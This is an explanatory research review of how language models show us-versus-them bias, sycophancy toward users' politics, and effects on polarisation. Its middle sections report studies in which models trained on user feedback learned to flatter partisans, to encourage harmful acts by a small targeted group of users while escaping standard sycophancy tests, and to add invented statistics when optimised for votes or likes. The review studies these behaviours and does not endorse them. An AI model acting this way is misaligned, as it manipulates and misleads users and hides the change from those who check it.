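Sentences about both "us" and "them" became less positive, but the drop was smaller for "us", so the 361% does not show that the models became much more enthusiastic about their own side. In an invented example, 45% of "We are" sentences and 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. If the shares drop to 34% and 10%, the ratio rises to about 4.6, even though the model now says fewer positive things about "us". Similarly, in American feeling thermometer surveys, the gap between the parties grew mainly because people became colder towards the other side.

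Hu and colleagues then filtered the tweets used to train the smallest GPT-2, removing half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all the sentences of one kind lowered both biases further, and removing all of both kinds brought the model back to roughly its original level of bias or below it. This is good evidence that those sentences cause most of the increase, because the rest of the training stayed the same. But the experiment used a very small model from 2019, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). It also started with unusually hostile text, so filtering the far more varied text behind a modern chatbot might have less effect.

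### Sentences from real conversations

A model might behave differently when it is helping someone. Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of real conversations for sentences starting with "We are" or "They are". WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million with 25 models. The researchers found 25,395 sentences, of which users had written fewer than 5,000.

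The chatbots' "We are" sentences were 80% more likely to be positive, and their "They are" sentences were 57% more likely to be negative. The second figure was 158% for users, who were much more hostile to "them" than the chatbots were but about as warm towards "us". Hu and colleagues' preprint gives separate results for the two collections, and both show the same difference. In WildChat, the hostility ratio was 1.40 for ChatGPT and 2.20 for its users. In LMSYS, it was 1.78 for the models and 3.08 for the users.

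On average, then, these users would have read less hostile language about "them" than they wrote. We can't tell what happened in any one conversation, because the researchers didn't pair each reply with the message before it. A chatbot that used hostile language only in reply to hostile messages could produce the same averages as one that used mildly hostile language with everybody. Some of the chatbot's sentences may also come from letters, stories or advertisements that users had asked it to write.

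### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in Hu and colleagues' study date from 2019 to 2024. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sentence test on five later models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1) and again found a difference in tone. "They are" sentences scored 0.47 lower on average than "We are" sentences on a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy).

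Prama and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score each sentence from 0 to 100 for favouritism or hostility. It scored both the models' ordinary output and what they wrote after being told to consider themselves a liberal or a conservative. The table gives the average hostility score of "They are" sentences for the four models with a full set of published scores.

| Model | No political identity | Told to be a liberal | Told to be a conservative |
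|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

A few words giving the models a political identity made their output more hostile in every case. The words near "they" shifted from ones such as "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing", which read like descriptions of a scene, to ones such as "hypocritical" and "intolerant". Naming the opposing party as the target raised hostility by a further 8% to 9% on average.

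These scores can't be compared with Hu and colleagues' odds ratios, so they can't show whether the newer models are more or less biased than the old ones. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored its own sentences as well as the other models', and its scores differed from human ones by an average of 12.6 points. Prama and colleagues describe DeepSeek-3.1 as the only one of the five without out-group hostility in its ordinary output, yet its score was higher than GPT-4.1's. The evidence that adding a political identity raises scores is stronger, because the increase appears within each model under the same judge.

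That increase shows what the models can write when someone asks for a partisan voice, but it doesn't show how they respond to partisan users. A user who mentions voting Republican hasn't asked the chatbot to write as a Republican and may get a neutral answer.

Other recent tests also find that naming a group affects how models respond. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, had models from six families interact as agents for 500 turns. The agents favoured members of their own group only when they could see group labels. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models' attitudes to a style of speech common among young people in multiethnic Dutch cities. Telling a model to answer as a speaker of Straattaal shifted its evaluations by 56 points from its ordinary answers, compared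 with 12 points when it was told to answer as an outsider. This test measured attitudes to a language variety, so it provides little evidence about politics.

Developers can reduce the bias with more training. Prama and colleagues trained three older models on balanced moral judgements about biased sentences and cut the difference in sentiment by up to 69%. They also tested OLMoE, a small model with public training data, which scored much lower than the other models (20 for favouritism and 13 for hostility). They attribute its low scores to the absence of social media from its training text. This explanation fits the experiment with tweets, but OLMoE also differs from the other models in size and design, and nobody has trained a version of it with social media added.

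Removing the bias directly from a finished model looks harder. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, searched for its source inside two versions of GPT-2 and two Llama models. They replaced the signals on individual connections between a model's internal components with signals from an altered prompt, such as one with a meaningless placeholder instead of the group's name, and estimated how much each replacement changed the bias. A small number of connections, mostly in the middle and later stages of processing, accounted for a substantial part of the bias.

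Interfering with those connections reduced the bias more than interfering with randomly chosen ones, but it also made the models noticeably worse at judging grammar and predicting ordinary text. The important connections changed after further training, even on the complete works of Shakespeare. The models therefore seem to produce "us and them" language with many of the same connections they use for language in general.

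### Why ratings reward agreement

Training on people's ratings seems to make chatbots more polite about out-groups in general. But it can also make chatbots more likely to agree with users, including those hostile to a particular out-group.

In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier behavior.

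A slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit in this process. Suppose two answers are equally good, one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 55% of the time. A standard reward model will learn to score it higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

When the chatbot has been trained to the best balance between reward and penalty, its odds of giving the agreeing answer have grown by a factor of

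e^(0.20 / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a chatbot that used to agree half the time will now agree 55% of the time, exactly as often as the raters preferred. If β is 0.1, its odds of agreeing grow about 7.4 times, and it agrees 88% of the time. No rater wanted a chatbot that agrees so often. In practice raters also care about accuracy, which works against agreement whenever the user is wrong and the rater notices.

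According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), early work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, that people may rate answers more highly when these support their own biases, and that training on ratings may contribute to sycophancy. It was still unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much the models had already learned from ordinary text.

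Hu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why chatbots trained on ratings still favour "us", but they didn't test this. Ratings can discourage insults to groups while still encouraging agreement with the user. A paid rater can easily recognise an insult and mark it down, but agreement is harder to penalise because it is often correct.

### Training on users' own feedback

Companies can also train chatbots on free feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. A model trained on paid ratings can learn only what pleases raters on average, because it normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to please different users in different ways.

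Williams and colleagues tested where this might lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model simulated the users and gave the answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising.

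In one of their four settings, simulated users asked about politically charged topics. The setting had 12,800 different opening situations, each followed by a single answer. The users' phrasing revealed their opinions, and they gave better feedback when the chatbot agreed with them. The chatbot was already quite sycophantic at the start and became more so during training, until it strongly agreed with even the most extreme views.

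A chatbot trained in this way would tell each side that it was right, and this mirroring could pull opposing groups apart. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do this from approval alone. It can't show how likely this is in practice, because the researchers built a preference for agreement into every simulated user in the political setting. They argue that only some real users need to give similar feedback for the effect to occur. They also measured agreement with the user's opinions, and a model can agree with an extreme position on immigration without expressing contempt for the people who reject it.

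Another experiment by Williams and colleagues supports the argument about a minority of users. Users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the researchers made only 2% of them reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It is reasonable to guess that a model would single out a few extreme partisans in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this version with political questions.

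The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the political setting, this filter caught much of the problematic behaviour, but the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from the borderline cases that got through. Standard tests for sycophancy often gave the chatbot about the same score after training as before, so a company could train a chatbot to flatter partisans without its usual checks detecting the change.

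Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback. The problem can occur in released products too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o.

### Competing for votes and likes

Agreement is only one way to win approval. A political speechwriter wants voters to prefer one candidate to another, and might achieve that by attacking opponents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win this kind of competition.

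The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for office and writing social media posts. In the election task, a model read the biography of a real candidate for Congress and wrote two versions of a one-paragraph campaign statement, with instructions to be compelling but stay faithful to the biography. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each read both versions, explained their thoughts and voted for one.

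El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the votes. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains only on the statement most of the audience chose and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two statements, which could help it learn why one won.

They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new candidates. The audience chose between statements by the trained and untrained versions of each model, so a 50% win rate would mean that training hadn't helped. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, checked the statements for populist language.

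| Model and training method | Votes above 50% | Share of statements with populist language | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 26.7% → 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 points | 23.0% → 24.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% | 8.5% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 4.9% gain in vote share "coincides with" 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and they kept this wording for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. But the two figures come from different models. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points with an 8.5% rise in populist language, while Qwen gained 2.4 points with a 12.5% rise. The largest absolute increase in populist language was a little over 3 statements in every 100.

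The increase in populist language was small, but it appeared in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income, populist language rose by 14% to 25%. Invented statistics in campaign statements rose by 22% to 27% with the first audience but showed no average change with the second.

This doesn't necessarily show more hostility to an out-group. GPT-4o checked whether each statement used "charged populist language", with "take back", "fight for the people" and "the system is broken" as examples. A candidate can use all three phrases without attacking the other party or any social group. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 statements, but they were checking for the same kind of language.

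El and Zou give one example that includes an attack. Before training, a model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training with either method, it had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This is clearly "us and them" language, but they don't report how many of the populist statements contained anything similar. Training for votes produced slightly more populist phrasing, at least some of it hostile to opponents.

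We can learn even less about groups from the social media task. The models wrote posts about news articles, and the audience chose which of two posts to "like". Qwen trained with text feedback beat its untrained version by 7.5 points. The share of its posts containing figures that were not in the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which is the 188.6% increase in disinformation given in the abstract. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them contained invented figures. El and Zou checked the posts for such figures and for encouragement of dangerous behaviour. They didn't check for populism or hostility to a group, so we can't tell from the gain in engagement whether divisive posts earn more likes.

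A simulated audience also leaves the main question about users unanswered. GPT-4o-mini decided how each character in the first audience would vote, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The models may have learned what wins votes from GPT-4o-mini when it plays a character, which may differ from what persuades real voters. Real voters usually know which party a candidate belongs to, and many would vote for their own party's candidate whatever the statement said. They can also look up a suspicious claim and punish the candidate for it, as El and Zou acknowledge.

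A vote also doesn't show how a statement changes its reader's feelings. A real voter might choose the candidate who attacks the "radical progressive left" without coming to think worse of Democrats, while a Democrat who rejects that candidate might end up disliking Republicans more.

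## Audits of whether answers change with the user's politics

Most of the tests described so far gave the model no information about the user, so they couldn't show whether Democrats and Republicans get different answers. Researchers study this with audits, in which they send a model the same prepared questions, vary who seems to be asking, and compare the answers.

Early audits were simpler. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) turned tweets about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change into 333 plain statements of opinion and sent them to five chatbots, including an early version of ChatGPT. On average, the replies were about three times as likely to agree as to disagree, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2 across the chatbots. Because each message stated the opinion the chatbot was responding to, the test couldn't show whether a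 user's politics would affect the answer to a neutral question, such as how tariffs have affected the country.

### Telling a model the user's side

The most direct way to vary the user's politics is to tell the model which side the user is on. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 models and 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Each model rated its agreement with every statement from −2 to +2 when told nothing about the user, when told the user was on the left, and when told the user was on the right. A model's position on each pair is its rating of the right-wing statement minus its rating of the left-wing one, which ranges from −4 (fully left) to +4 (fully right).

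All 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's politics. With no information about the user, 20 of them leaned left, but most leaned right when the note described a right-wing user. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models. They were largest on the economy and public security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions. The models' default lean is less informative, because other language models wrote the statements and may have made the left-wing ones easier to agree with, as Soares and colleagues acknowledge.

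A small shift on this index doesn't always mean that a model avoids flattering the user. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had one of the smallest shifts, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was. A model that agrees with both statements in every pair scores close to 0 in all three conditions, so it looks independent of the user's politics.

Real users seldom say they are left-wing or right-wing, and an explicit label seems to be the strongest cue a model can get. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the effects of different facts about a user and found that a stated ideology shifted models' positions far more than race, gender, age or education did. Replacing one side's term for a disputed subject with the other side's also reversed the model's position in 16.9% of comparisons for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three commercial ones. A model may therefore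 adapt to a user's wording even if the user never mentions a party.

### Users who argue without naming a party

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to work out the user's politics from the conversation. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five characters, ranging from a progressive activist to a populist right-wing one. Each character came in three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic) and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o, and with Grok. The characters argued for their views but never stated their ideology. The researchers ran each combination of character and tone 100 times and used several measures:

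- **Agreement.** The character tried to win the chatbot over. It typed one codeword when it judged that it had succeeded and another when it gave up.
- **Similarity.** Software compared the meaning of the character's messages with the meaning of the replies.
- **Recommendations.** The researchers recorded which news outlets, books and even restaurants the chatbot suggested.
- **Factual confidence.** After the conversation, the chatbot rated from 0 to 100 how confident we can be that humans cause global warming, that the 2020 US elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. It also answered three related questions in its own words.

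*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and the effect was strongest for the extreme characters. Both chatbots recommended more conservative news outlets to conservatives and more liberal ones to liberals, although Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did. Book recommendations followed a similar pattern. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the populist right-wing character.

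The figure of 60% to 90% is hard to interpret. A language model playing a partisan decided when the chatbot had come to agree with it, and may have counted a polite concession as agreement. The characters' positions were also sometimes compatible, so a chatbot could agree with both without changing its own. For example, the mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure and that both parties should trust them, while the mainstream liberal believed that American elections are already very secure.

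The factual questions avoid this problem because every character's conversation ended with the same ones. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said no to the far-right character in about 60% to 70% of its answers, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and liberal characters. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT told practically every character that vaccines don't do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming didn't vary with the character's politics. So it adapted its answers where it could hedge, but even then it seldom endorsed the false claim.

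Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, since their characters expressed a clearer and more consistent ideology than most people do. To check for a similar effect among real users, they used WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Hu and colleagues had searched for "we" and "they" sentences. They listed 60 pairs of terms that the two American parties use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They then scored the user's side and ChatGPT's side of 7,674 political conversations from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms), excluding those in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

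For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32. Replies to someone who used only conservative terms would therefore score about 0.64 higher, on average, than replies to someone who used only liberal ones. The 0.32 figure barely changed when the researchers controlled for the topic, the user's country and the model version. It was slightly higher, at 0.42, when they compared different conversations by the same user, so ChatGPT seems to have responded more to the wording of each conversation than to anything it had retained about the user.

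However, repeating a user's term is weak evidence of agreement. If someone asks about voter fraud and ChatGPT replies that voter fraud is extremely rare, it uses a conservative term while rejecting the conservative claim. The WildChat result suggests that chatbots adopt users' vocabulary in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often they also adopt the associated opinions.

### Real accounts before the 2026 midterms

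The Princeton audit described at the start of the report came closer to normal use. The Algorithms+Elections Project used the accounts of real users, not invented ones, in five states with competitive Senate races, so ChatGPT could draw on its memory of each person's conversations. A browser extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, and the two AI judges scored the answers without being told which ones had used memory.

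Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.6 points on average, and that two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 points of the gap, and chance for the rest. A researcher who asked once in each setting couldn't separate the two.

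After this correction, turning memory on changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that researchers use to compare effects measured on different scales. That counts changes in either direction. On average, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party.

These effects are small. The researchers equate 0.12 SD with roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale from −3 to +3, so 0.10 SD is about 0.08 points. The average would be the same if memory moved one answer in twelve by a full point and did not change the rest. If the shift was equally large for both parties, memory moved the answers that Democrats and Republicans received about 0.17 points further apart. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an open endorsement, and both came with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, because the researchers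 found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited.

The audit probably misses some of the adaptation that users experience. It can't detect tailoring based on the user's name and location, which ChatGPT can often see even with memory off. The questions were also prepared in advance and neutrally worded, whereas people asking for themselves might use the loaded terms that ChatGPT tended to repeat in WildChat. On the other hand, the estimate of 0.10 SD is only just statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

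A chatbot may also adapt more as it learns more about a user. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025) collected two weeks of GPT-4.1-Mini conversations from 38 people, who sent about 90 messages each. It then tested whether two models, when given these histories, produced political explanations that reflected the participant's viewpoint. According to MIT News, personalisation over long conversations often made models more agreeable or more likely to mirror the user.

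### The argument that chatbots moderate their users

All the audits above found that answers lean towards the user, but several writers expect chatbots to bring people closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He thinks social media moved influence from experts to the general public, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology. The idea is that people with very different feeds will hear much the same account of the facts if they all ask a chatbot.

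John Burn-Murdoch tested this for the Financial Times later that month. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had the main chatbots discuss each one several times with simulated users. Half of these users had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the rest had no political background. Hvylya reports that every chatbot nudged users away from the extremes. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but hardline conservatives towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch found that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbot knew their politics. He also argued that AI companies have commercial reasons to be accurate.

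Burn-Murdoch's analysis calculated changes in simulated users' opinions rather than measuring changes in real people's. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that each user's final opinion was an average of their starting position, weighted at 80%, and the chatbot's reply, weighted at 20%. Burn-Murdoch justified this approach by citing a study in Science, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people. Rosen-Birch objects that its results can't show how much an ordinary conversation changes someone's opinion.

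The method also limits what the analysis could have found, because a fixed 80/20 average moves every user closer to the chatbot's position. Hardliners become more moderate whenever the chatbot's replies are less extreme than their own views. The analysis provides evidence of the replies' political positions, but the users' movement toward them is an assumption built into the method.

A chatbot's average political lean may hide extreme answers on particular topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models' overall lean was small, which the paper attributes to extreme views on different topics cancelling each other out. A chatbot that gave a far-left answer on one issue and a far-right answer on another would look moderate overall, but it could pull a user toward more extreme views on both.

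### How both findings can be true

A chatbot can shift its answers towards each user's politics and still give answers closer to the centre than the user's own position. For example, on the tax question put to the Greens and the Oranges, the invented parties from earlier sections, positions run from 0 (cut taxes a lot) to 10 (raise them a lot). Suppose a chatbot answers 5 to someone it knows nothing about, 6 to any Green and 4 to any Orange. Like Burn-Murdoch, we can assume that each user moves 20% of the way towards the chatbot's answer.

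| User | Starting position | Chatbot's answer | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Green | 9.0 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Strong Orange | 1.0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Mild Green | 5.5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Mild Orange | 4.5 | 4 | 4.4 |

An audit like the one in Brazil would correctly report that the chatbot tells each party what it wants to hear. An analysis like the one in the Financial Times would correctly report that it moderates hardliners, since the gap between the strong partisans shrinks from 8 to 6.8. But the same chatbot pushes the mild partisans apart, from a gap of 1 to a gap of 1.2. The general rule is

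new gap = 0.8 × gap between the users + 0.2 × gap between the answers

so two users move apart only if the chatbot's answers to them are further apart than they already are. The leaning still has a cost for the strong partisans. If the chatbot had answered 5 to everybody, their gap would have shrunk to 6.4.

Bisbee and colleagues found that answers adapted most to extreme characters, which weakens the moderating effect but doesn't necessarily reverse it. If the chatbot answered 8 to the strong Green and 2 to the strong Orange, the gap between them would still narrow to 7.6. The chatbot would drive them apart only if its answers were more extreme than their own views.

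The effect on a whole population therefore depends on how many people hold mild views and how far the chatbot's answers lean towards those views. ChatGPT's answers about illegal voting fit the pattern for hardliners. They were more hesitant with the far-right character than with the others, but still mostly rejected the claim. The Brazilian results are harder to reconcile with moderation. When Soares and colleagues stated the user's side, the models gave fewer neutral ratings and more strong disagreement, so their answers became more extreme as well as more agreeable. A model that can give only a rating, without qualifications, may treat the label as a hint about which answer the user wants.

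### Simulated users, AI judges and developer access

Much of this evidence comes from conversations between language models. Bisbee and colleagues worried that their simulated users might move toward the chatbot's position, which would make the two sides look closer even without flattery. They had GPT-4o check the conversations, and in most conditions it judged that the simulated users had held their positions at least 85% of the time. This check doesn't show that the simulated users are realistic, and the researchers accept that real users write shorter, looser and less well-argued messages. The same doubt applies to Burn-Murdoch's analysis, which also uses simulated users in place of people.

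The Princeton audit compares a chatbot's answers with memory on and with memory off, so bias in the AI judges largely cancels out. If a judge is wrong about how much answers favour the Democrats, its scores will be off by a similar amount in both conditions. The same error would affect a claim that a chatbot is centre-left, because that claim depends on where the judge places the centre.

Human judges also disagree. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded conversations for flattery, pushback and similar behaviour. Their scores for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other, and the main results were the same whoever did the grading.

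How researchers access the model may matter more. Most auditors use developer access, which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. It is cheap and easy to automate, but it bypasses parts of the consumer product, such as its standing instructions and memory. Kirgis and colleagues tested the difference by running the same 20-turn conversations through developer access and the consumer product. Another language model played users with delusions, conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific ideas.

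GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through developer access as it did in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT behaved worse. Auditors therefore can't correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same developer version two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed, so an audit can go out of date even when no model change has been announced.

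These conversations were about delusions, not party politics, but the gap between developer access and the chatbot interface also appears on other topics. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes, using nine tests that included one for social bias and one for sycophancy. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through developer access, though the gap varied considerably by system and test. Copying publicly available versions of the products' standing instructions into the developer requests did not reliably remove the gap.

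In an October 2026 study, researchers at the design studio Convovo used developer access to ask a Grok model and a GPT model whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT mostly picked the Democrat even in heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the Princeton audit supports this, since ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone there. But Convovo also banned hedging, and a model that must choose may pick the same party every time even if its preference is slight. Without a test that changes only the means of access or only the question, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference between the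 two audits.

### From answers to users

Every result in this section describes the text of chatbots' answers. A Turkish news report on the Brazilian study, *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor* (Yıldırım, 2026), quotes outside experts who stress this. Petter Törnberg, who led the work on partisan feedback described earlier, warns against assuming that chatbots always increase polarisation and suggests they might sometimes reduce it by helping people consider other viewpoints.

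The evidence for the moderation thesis has the same gap. Some experiments have found that chatbots made real people less attached to conspiracy theories or shifted their partisan attitudes. But Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that those chatbots were designed to challenge users' views with evidence. We can't assume that an ordinary, agreeable chatbot would have the same effect.

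Audits score what a chatbot writes, so they don't show how users react to it. A chatbot might tell far-right users that concerns about illegal voting are understandable but that investigators found no evidence of it. One user might accept the correction because it was polite. Another might remember only that the chatbot called the concerns understandable. A third might decide that the chatbot was hiding something and come to dislike Democrats more.

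## Experiments that make a chatbot more or less agreeable

Researchers test how people react to an agreeable chatbot by randomly assigning them to chatbots that agree more or less readily, then comparing the groups. Three teams have run large experiments of this kind, one on political opinions and two on quarrels and close relationships.

### Political opinions after a short conversation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four versions of the conversation:

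- **Agreeable.** The chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control.
- **Disagreeable.** It had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to others.
- **Unprompted.** It discussed gun control with no special instructions.
- **Control.** It talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third (1,183 people) added Claude and Gemini. Each sample had similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

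Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. An extremity shift of that size would move someone who rated their support for gun control at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 to about 83. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that disagreeable chatbots also reduced certainty.

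If both shifts in extremity are relative to the people who chatted about pets, the agreeable and disagreeable groups ended up about 5 points apart. Nearly half of that gap comes from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. Researchers who had tested only those two chatbots would have found an effect almost twice as large as that of the agreeable chatbot alone, and might have attributed all of it to flattery.

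The unprompted chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so this result doesn't prove that an ordinary chatbot has none. Each group had about 270 people. If individual changes in extremity had an SD of 12 points (an invented figure), two groups of that size would have to differ by about 2 points to reach statistical significance, so an increase of 1 point would usually go undetected. The result does suggest that thinking about gun control doesn't explain the whole 2.68-point increase, because the unprompted group also spent the conversation on that subject and should otherwise have shown a similar increase.

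The agreeable chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot usually both praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment by giving some participants a chatbot that offered facts about the topic and others a chatbot that only validated or only disagreed.

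Iyer reports that the agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one did, but only when the chatbots offered facts. The selection of facts therefore seems to have changed people's opinions, while their enjoyment came mainly from being told they were right.

This supports the new-arguments explanation of group polarisation and fits Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which a chatbot that praised participants misled them no more than an ordinary one did. If a company made its chatbot less gushing but still let it pick only the facts that suit the user, the chatbot might become less pleasant but no less polarising.

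However, the evidence for this split is weaker than it looks. The experiment compared agreeing chatbots with disagreeing ones, so some of the difference may have come from facts against people's views making them more moderate. The first experiment suggests that chatbots can move people in both directions. Also, the gap was significant with facts and not significant without them, but two gaps of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. A stricter analysis would test whether the gap with facts was significantly larger than the gap without them.

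### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. They sent three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Another language model then sorted the answers into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action and those that explicitly didn't.

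| Prompts | Endorsement by humans | Average endorsement by the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature | not compared | 47% |

The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this figure averages the general requests and the Reddit posts. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the news site The Decoder reports that the models scored 38 to 55 points above the human baseline of 39% on general advice. On those requests, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

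The average also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Humans endorsed none of the Reddit posters because the researchers selected posts on which readers had already ruled against the poster. The calculation also left out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, so for a typical model it included only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. The models clearly take the user's side more often than people do, but 49 points is not a general measure of the difference.

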